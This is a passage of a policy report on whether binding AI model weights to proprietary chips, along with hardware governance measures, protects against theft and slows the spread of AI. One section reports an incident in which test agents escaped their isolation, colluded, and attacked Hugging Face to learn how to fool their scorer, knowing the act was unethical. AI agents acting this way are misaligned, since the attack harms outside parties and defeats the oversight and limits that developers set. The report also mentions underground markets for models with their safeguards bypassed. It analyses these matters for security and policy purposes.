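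RAND's requirements for SL5 include getting hardware only from the organization itself or an extremely reliable supplier, which favours proprietary chips. A developer that designs its own accelerator can inspect the whole design, which makes hidden flaws easier to find. However, a trusted outside supplier would also meet this requirement, and a company's "own" chip usually passes through other firms, as Jalapeño did.

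The table compares the four thieves. A "software tie" means the model is merely awkward to run elsewhere, and "encryption" means only approved machines can get the decryption key.

| Attacker | Obtaining the weights | Running them at all | Running them at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic thief | Little effect | A software tie stops many, unless someone publishes a working version; encryption stops nearly all | Usually too expensive anyway |
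| Insider on authorized machines | Encryption helps if the insider cannot reach a readable copy or the key | No effect on those machines | No effect; usage limits and monitoring matter more |
| Criminal group renting GPUs | Little effect | A software tie causes delay; encryption stops most groups | Higher costs and lower profits |
| State with chips and engineers | Little effect | A software tie causes a short delay; encryption requires a second theft | A serious burden only for very widespread use |

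The biggest differences are in the middle column, and most of them come from encryption, which doesn't require a proprietary chip.

### Stealing the methods instead

A chip restriction also does little to protect secrets that are not in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues look at the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Some are so simple that someone could learn them by overhearing one phone call.

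Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. Stolen methods take longer to become useful, but a rival with enough computing power, data and talent can apply them to several generations of its own models and adapt them to its own hardware. Stealing methods is therefore most attractive to large companies and states, which are also the attackers best able to get around a software tie. If developers locked their weights well, some of these attackers would probably put more effort into stealing methods.

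Encryption does offer a little protection here, because readable weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model.

### Most reported misuse involves no stolen weights

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. An illegal reseller sells access to buyers the developer never meant to have it.)

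A chip restriction on closed models would not have stopped the attackers from using open models or resold access to closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and run it on ordinary hardware. Requests made through resold access still go to the developer's own service, which runs on authorized chips. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

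A few months earlier, in July, experts told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models took considerable expertise and computing power to run. This lends some support to chip restrictions. If the effort of running a free model puts criminals off, the effort of running a stolen frontier model on unsuitable hardware should put off even more. But these hackers were already getting what they wanted from the official services, or from underground markets that sold versions with the safeguards bypassed.

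States misuse authorized services too. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, describes a Chinese-backed group that had Claude's agents do 80–90% of the work in each of its operations, with humans stepping in at only four to six points per intrusion. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-linked groups and criminals are increasingly adopting generative AI. In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups other than highly capable states to use or repurpose commercial and open models.

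These reports don't rule out the use of stolen weights. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. A group running a stolen model on its own machines would be at least as hard to detect. There is strong evidence that a great deal of misuse needs no theft, but much weaker evidence about how much harm secret copies may be doing.

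Developers of open models usually publish weights so that people can run them on whatever hardware they have. They could in principle publish only versions locked to certain chips, but that would defeat this purpose, and it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by giving tasks to tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker was involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist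 at the safety group Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they tended to help their peers.

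OpenAI had started these agents itself, for a test it had approved. A check on the chips would have passed, because the right models were running on the right hardware. Better isolation between the agents might have prevented the attack, and faster detection might have limited it. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but it did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It linked the two and told Hugging Face the next day.

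A chip restriction would matter more if a model, or a person using one, copied the weights to machines outside the developer's control. That is a reason to adopt a restriction as AI agents become more capable, but it would not make the agents safer on the machines they are supposed to use.

### Controls on the service

Besides filtering requests and closing accounts, a developer can release a model to only a few users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, and kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent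 some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ICAEW reports that OpenAI has given organizations such as British banks access to a specialist model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

These measures can prevent misuse that a chip restriction would not. They are far from perfect, as the trade in resold access shows, and they all depend on the weights staying under the developer's control. Someone who stole Mythos Preview would not need to be on Anthropic's list of approved users and would not face any filters.

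A chip restriction is most useful for models that a developer has decided not to release widely. It is also easier to apply to these models, because serving a small number of approved users presumably takes far fewer machines, which the developer could keep in one or two well-guarded places.

### When an extra layer helps

Security specialists assume that any single protection may fail. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists hardware-based encryption alongside access limits and storage on secure servers. A chip restriction can still protect the model after somebody has copied the file. How much it helps depends on this calculation:

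chance of a usable stolen copy = chance of copying the weights × chance of defeating the restriction once they have been copied

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of copying the weights. If a separate team guards the key and the attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the restriction, the chance of doing both is 2%. But if the same administrators control both the weights and the key, an attacker who has taken over their accounts may get past the restriction 90% of the time. The overall chance is then 9%, so the restriction barely reduces the risk. RAND therefore insists that the layers be independent.

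A restriction can also give a developer time to respond to a theft. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that files of this size make unauthorized copying easier to detect. A developer that noticed the theft of an encrypted model could replace the keys and tighten the rules for releasing them before the thief found a way to decrypt it. If the stolen copy was readable, the developer could do little, because nobody can recall it.

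A restriction also helps by making the developer decide exactly which machines may run the model. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems by SL2 and calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. With a list of approved machines, the security team would have a clear idea of what it has to guard and could treat an unexpected request for the key as a warning sign. A developer could keep such a list for Nvidia GPUs too, but the list will be easier to keep short if the developer relies on a single kind of chip in its own data centres.

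Binding a model to certain chips reduces flexibility and may draw attention away from other dangers, since engineers who spend a year on it have less time for insider threats, account checks or the isolation of AI agents. Encryption tied to approved machines is probably worth that effort for a company that already protects its weights well against ordinary criminals. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that protecting weights while they are in use was a strategic next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider the technology ready for production. A company that still lacks basic protections would gain more from adding those first, since most attackers will look for an easier way in than the chip.

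## Would it slow the spread of advanced AI?

Tying models to certain chips would probably do little to slow the spread of advanced AI. Competitors can train a model on another model's answers, build a similar one from scratch, or start from an open model, all without the original weights or the chips they run on. A shortage of good chips does hold competitors back, but it affects every model they want to train or run, and tying one company's model to one kind of chip would add little to that shortage.

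### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. For each token in an answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher produced. If the student assigned it 20%, the loss is 1.61, which falls to 0.22 once training raises the probability to 80%. Over billions of tokens, the student learns some of the teacher's knowledge and ways of working through problems, even if the two have different architectures.

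Collecting a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $5,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. Even at a hundred times that price, the answers would cost far less than the reported $78 million for training GPT-4.

Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models' abilities through distillation, or questioning the models on a massive scale, according to a Polish news report, Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026). The report describes the legal status of distillation as less clear than that of stealing trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, responding to US sanctions over a separate case of theft, credited the country's progress to long-term research and investment. Both sides have an interest in their version, and the accusations don't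 show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

A chip restriction would not stop distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, because the original model produces those answers on its developer's own approved chips. The developer has to prevent distillation through the service, for instance by detecting groups of accounts that send unusually large or systematic sets of questions.

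Some chip-bound models could even make distillation easier. Taalas's HC1, the chip with a model wired into it, produces about 17,000 tokens per second, or almost 1.5 billion a day. If a company sold a frontier model in this form, a buyer could collect answers at that rate without the developer seeing the questions.

### Open models and independent training

A competitor may not need the closed model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. The report also includes scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Alibaba and DeepSeek both publish the weights of at least some of their models.

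These scores work like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win is:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic led DeepSeek by 79 points, so voters should have preferred its answers about 61% of the time. That lead is modest, but the votes mostly reflect which answers people like. They are a weaker measure of performance on long, difficult tasks such as finding flaws in software, where the gap may well be bigger.

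The gap can also be measured in time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. In November 2026, Michael Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, put the US lead over China at nine months, up from between three and six. His figure compares countries, but it is relevant to open models because many of the strongest are Chinese.

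If these lags persist, a given level of ability would stay exclusive for only about a year even if the chip restriction worked perfectly, though a year can still be valuable. For example, a thief with a usable copy of Claude Mythos Preview would have cut short the head start that Anthropic gave selected organizations to secure their software.

### The falling price of a given ability

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the score.

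This limits how long an inefficient chip would hold anyone back. Suppose that a restriction leaves outsiders with chips that cost k times as much to use for the same work, and that prices fall by a factor of r each year. The extra cost disappears after this many months:

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(r)

Falling prices offset the fivefold penalty from the earlier examples of stolen models in about seven and a half months at Epoch AI's rate, or in 12 months if prices fall only fivefold a year. By then, an outsider pays what the restricted company's customers paid at the start.

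The calculation is rough. Prices fall partly because chips improve, so an outsider without access to the newer chips will not get the full reduction. The estimates also cover the price of using a model, which is a poor guide to the cost of training a new frontier model. The leading companies' costs fall too, so they can keep moving ahead.

### How far behind are Huawei's chips?

Competitors in China have the most trouble with frontier training, which takes huge numbers of chips. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, where Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It is one of China's largest AI data centres, but they estimate it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of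 the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

The table measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, a unit researchers often use. The Horinger figures are from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and the TPU figure is from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The figures for rented computing are from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story.

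| Computing capacity | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 (implied by the 7% figure) | About 1.2 million |
| TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 million |
| Foreign cloud computing available to China, 2026 | 1 million |
| Foreign cloud computing available to China, end of 2027 (forecast) | 2.8 million |

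In three months, Broadcom shipped TPUs with almost 25 times Horinger's total capacity. Competitors cannot currently match the supply of the leading proprietary chips.

Two estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia in total computing power, but they differ on the size of the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. A more detailed analysis by Epoch AI is based on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. It projects that Nvidia's lead in usable supplies of this memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about a hundredfold lead in computing power. The two estimates probably cover different years or count different supplies.

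### DeepSeek on the Ascend 950

Huawei's chips are already good enough to run AI models for customers. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company said the chips were handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second.

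Most of the input tokens were cached, meaning the system had already processed them and could reuse the results. The chips would have taken longer to start answering if all the text had been new. DeepSeek also chose which two hours to report, and the figures cover inference only. Still, a service with paying customers is better evidence than a laboratory test. DeepSeek put the revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices (连, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*).

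The same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so DeepSeek can use whichever chips it can get. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026).

There is less evidence about training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

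### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use it over the internet. The foreign computing available to China in 2026 is equivalent to a million H100s, which is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2 has. But it is presumably spread over many sites and customers, which makes it less suitable for training one very large model.

Keeping a proprietary chip in its owner's data centres prevents anyone from taking it, but the owner also has to know who is renting it. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, so it depends on them to check their own customers, who may be acting for someone else.

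The forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 may be too high. Parekh writes that Chinese AI companies had stayed close to the frontier with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models. He writes that the US government and AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026.

### The theft of Google's chip secrets

Proprietary designs can be stolen. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The documents described the architecture of TPUs, Google's GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.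 Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Ding received a 12-month prison sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions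 on his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four firms connected with it.

The case shows that an insider can take detailed plans for a proprietary chip without much skill. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is much weaker evidence that stolen plans let a competitor build the chip. Ding's promises to investors don't show that he could build a working supercomputer, and anyone with the plans would still need a factory able to make the chip. Even Huawei, which has far more resources than a startup, is limited to older manufacturing processes.

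Stolen chip designs could help a competitor port a model whose software was written for only one chip. They would help much less if the model were encrypted with a secret key in each chip, provided that the stolen documents didn't include the keys.

### Does a shortage of chips slow rivals down?

The argument that it does rests on simple arithmetic. If two developers use their chips equally well, the time they need to train the same model depends on how much computing capacity they have:

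training time = total computation / (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

A training run that took 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger. The same ratio applies to inference, so Horinger could run about seven copies of a model for every 100 that Colossus 2 could run. That difference matters a great deal if a country wants AI agents to do a large share of its research or hacking.

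The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping US export controls. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 GPUs in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This implies that withholding the chips has a large effect on China's computing power for at least a few years.

Evidence about the resulting models is less clear. Parekh reports that the US lead has grown, which fits the argument. But a nine-month lead is small compared with a gap in chip production of 25-fold or more. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of the shortage through efficient engineering, rented chips and distillation, so having fewer chips does not make a developer's models proportionally less capable.

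### Does it push them to build their own?

The opposing argument is that people who lose access to a product will pay for a substitute that whoever imposed the restriction can't control. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (凤凰网, 2026) traces China's current effort to build substitutes to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Many Chinese technology companies then realized that they could suddenly lose a chip or an operating system they depended on.

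The article also describes how relations between model developers and chipmakers have changed. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip designs. The visit may have been around 2024, according to the article. DeepSeek now prioritizes working with Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, according to a person close to the company. In its December statement, DeepSeek said it hoped that publishing the code would help more teams use Chinese chips.

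Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Each company that has to use Huawei's chips finds and fixes some of those faults, which makes the software easier for the next company to use.

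It is difficult to say how much of this effort the restrictions caused. Hugging Face points out that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, and its government would probably have wanted them anyway. Export controls also make the substitute chips they encourage harder to produce. Somala and Bye conclude that the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of increasing production, and that the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

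### Are export controls a fair comparison?

Export controls are the closest real example of restricting AI hardware, but they restrict chips, not models. Without Nvidia's GPUs, DeepSeek has less capacity for everything it does. If Anthropic ran Claude only on TPUs, DeepSeek would have as many chips as before. It might find GPUs easier to rent, since Anthropic would no longer be competing for them. The evidence that chip scarcity slows competitors therefore mostly supports controlling chips.

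A company that refuses to sell or rent its chips to outsiders is in effect imposing a private export control. Google was closer to doing this before it began selling TPU systems. A refusal by Google would have had less effect than a government's export control, because outsiders could still buy chips from Nvidia or AMD.

The incentive to build substitutes is probably weaker as well. Huawei lost suppliers it relied on, whereas a competitor that never had Claude's weights loses nothing when Anthropic locks them. Open models could be an exception. If American developers published only models that ran on American chips, anyone without those chips would have good reason to choose a Chinese model instead. Huawei would gain customers, and more of the world's AI would run on hardware that the United States has no influence over.

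## Do control features in chips depend on the chips being proprietary?

Control features do not depend on a chip being proprietary. The best-developed ones target Nvidia's GPUs, which are on general sale. Nvidia announced in late 2026 that some foreign cloud companies would have to run software that confirms where their GPUs are. A regulator may find a rule easier to apply when only a few companies design the chips, but a company that designs chips for its own use may never export them or let an outsider inspect them.

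Control features in chips, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, mostly help a government or treaty partner check on whoever has the chips. The locks on model weights described earlier have a different purpose.

### Location, licences, links and workloads

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four main types of feature, drawing on a 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

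The simplest is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. Even Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The chip is probably within 800 kilometres, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed.

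A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because heavy traffic or an indirect route can delay a message from a nearby chip. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from 100 kilometres away or from almost 6,000. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate.

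*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, by the policy analyst Dorsey (2026), notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

The second type is a licence that expires. A regulator issues a digital key that allows the chip to do a set number of operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days, and its owner would then need another. In a scheme RAND described, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

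The researcher James Petrie has proposed a stricter version, in which thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. According to Ansari, each block requires fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so they would take up little space, but nobody has built a working prototype.

Limits on linking chips target the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The manufacturer could assemble chips into a fixed group with fast links inside it and slow ones to everything else. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of the chips it connects to and connect to no more than a set number, which only a regulator could raise. Fixed groups would make it harder for operators to replace failed chips, and chips in large clusters fail fairly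 often.

One proposal would limit links outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending one 16-bit number for every weight in a trillion-weight model would take at least 33 minutes, compared with 33 seconds at 60 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links between Huawei's Ascend 910A chips. This kind of limit may not stay useful for long, because training methods that need less communication are improving. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

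The last type is a report on the chip's workload. A chip could count its operations and sign the total, which would let a regulator confirm that the figure came from that chip. The H100 already has counters like this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are not secure against an owner who wants to cheat. A more detailed report could show that a developer had run a particular safety test or avoided a banned dataset, without revealing the model.

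Software can also estimate from a cluster's use of power, memory and network connections whether it is training AI. Researchers have achieved 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when operators cooperated. Ansari found no systematic test against operators trying to disguise their work.

Most of these reports concern training. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) includes a hardware-backed certificate for each output among the twenty mechanisms it surveys, but rates it as still needing research. It lists no such feature from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Vertex AI service, so customers can't yet get a certificate with an answer from Claude, GPT or Gemini.

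### How a flexible guarantee would work

A chip with a fixed built-in limit may stay in use long after the limit stops making sense. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, that could check many different rules and accept new ones later. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

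The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. In the most robust version, the processor has direct access to the data going in and out of the accelerator. A typical check would go like this:

1. The parties agree on a rule, such as a maximum amount of computation for one training run. The processor accepts the rule only if enough of the approved parties have authorized it.
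2. The processor records what the accelerator does. It exchanges encrypted messages with the processors on other chips, so that a developer can't hide a large job by splitting it up.
3. It compares the records with the rule on the spot, without showing the developer's model or data to an auditor.
4. It issues a signed statement that the work complied. If the parties have also agreed on enforcement, it can block work that would break the rule.

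If the parties only want to verify what has happened, it is enough for the enclosure to show visible damage after tampering, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcing promises about the future requires more protection, because a country could openly break the enclosures and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the device should erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator when someone tries to break in.

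FlexHEG could produce evidence about how much computation a developer used, the training data and techniques, and the conditions under which a model runs. It could also help prove that something did not happen, such as the secret training of a large model. Suppose a data centre can perform at most 10²⁶ operations per month, roughly the capacity of 100,000 chips at the speed in the licence example. If signed records account for 97% of that capacity, at most 3 × 10²⁴ operations are unexplained. The EU's AI Act applies extra obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the data centre could not have secretly trained such a model from scratch that month. But the unexplained operations from four such months would be enough to train one, so inspectors would need nearly complete records over a long period.

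### When could flexHEG be ready?

Petrie and his colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". They expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules, and say very strong physical protection could take several years.

Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finish the huge data centres planned for the second half of the decade. But for the most secure option, they expect it to take one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total and finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

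There are faster options, but they give up some security.

| Change to the accelerator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware built in | Best security and access to data | Needs years of work and the manufacturer's help |
| Hardware added to existing chips | Can cover chips already in use | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| New firmware | Quick to deploy, and signed firmware is hard to replace | Relies on existing security, and outsiders may struggle to check it on a proprietary chip |
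| New software | Quick to deploy | Easy to alter or replace |

Cost may be less of an obstacle than time. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. These figures are targets, since nobody has built a complete system whose cost could be measured.

### Which features work now?

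Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. Engineers could build "near-term" mechanisms without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to be built. The table shows the ratings for the features discussed here.

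| Feature | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay, using software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences that use existing chip security | Near-term |
| Expiring licences that could withstand a state | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking, built into the chip | Speculative |
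| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

Nine of the twenty mechanisms can be used now in at least one form. They include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls, and none needs a new feature in the chip. A regulator can start with these while engineers develop the rest. But they give much less detail about what a chip is doing, and billing records don't cover companies that own their hardware.

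Treaties between rivals would depend most on the least mature features, such as secure counting of operations. Ansari suggests making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment, because no chip is likely to withstand every attack by a state. That seems reasonable for countries that want to detect cheating, but it would be too weak for a rule that must never be broken.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

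American lawmakers have focused on location. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. Periodic on-site audits also count, so the Commerce Department could choose audits and leave the chips unchanged.

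The department would also have a year to set rules for reporting evidence of tampering and cases where a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still held by someone permitted to have it. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, thinks this is far too slow and wants unannounced inspections, because a company with advance warning could move chips before auditors arrive.

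The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the remark.

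Independent experts supported Foster's account, telling Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop". The fund also argues that the industry is setting an impossible condition by demanding proof on a global scale before any global deployment. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of businesses that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the Act, although they might gain customers from it.

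Nvidia's own actions are stronger evidence that basic tracking is possible. In December 2025 it announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help customers monitor their chips. A year later it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Commerce Department. The requirement covers only some customers, and Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

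The Act's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Banks's office shared a news report that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and one to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

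On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress could release the defence package within days. None of the three was law as of 5 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

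Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before each chip could connect.

### Few designers, but many designs

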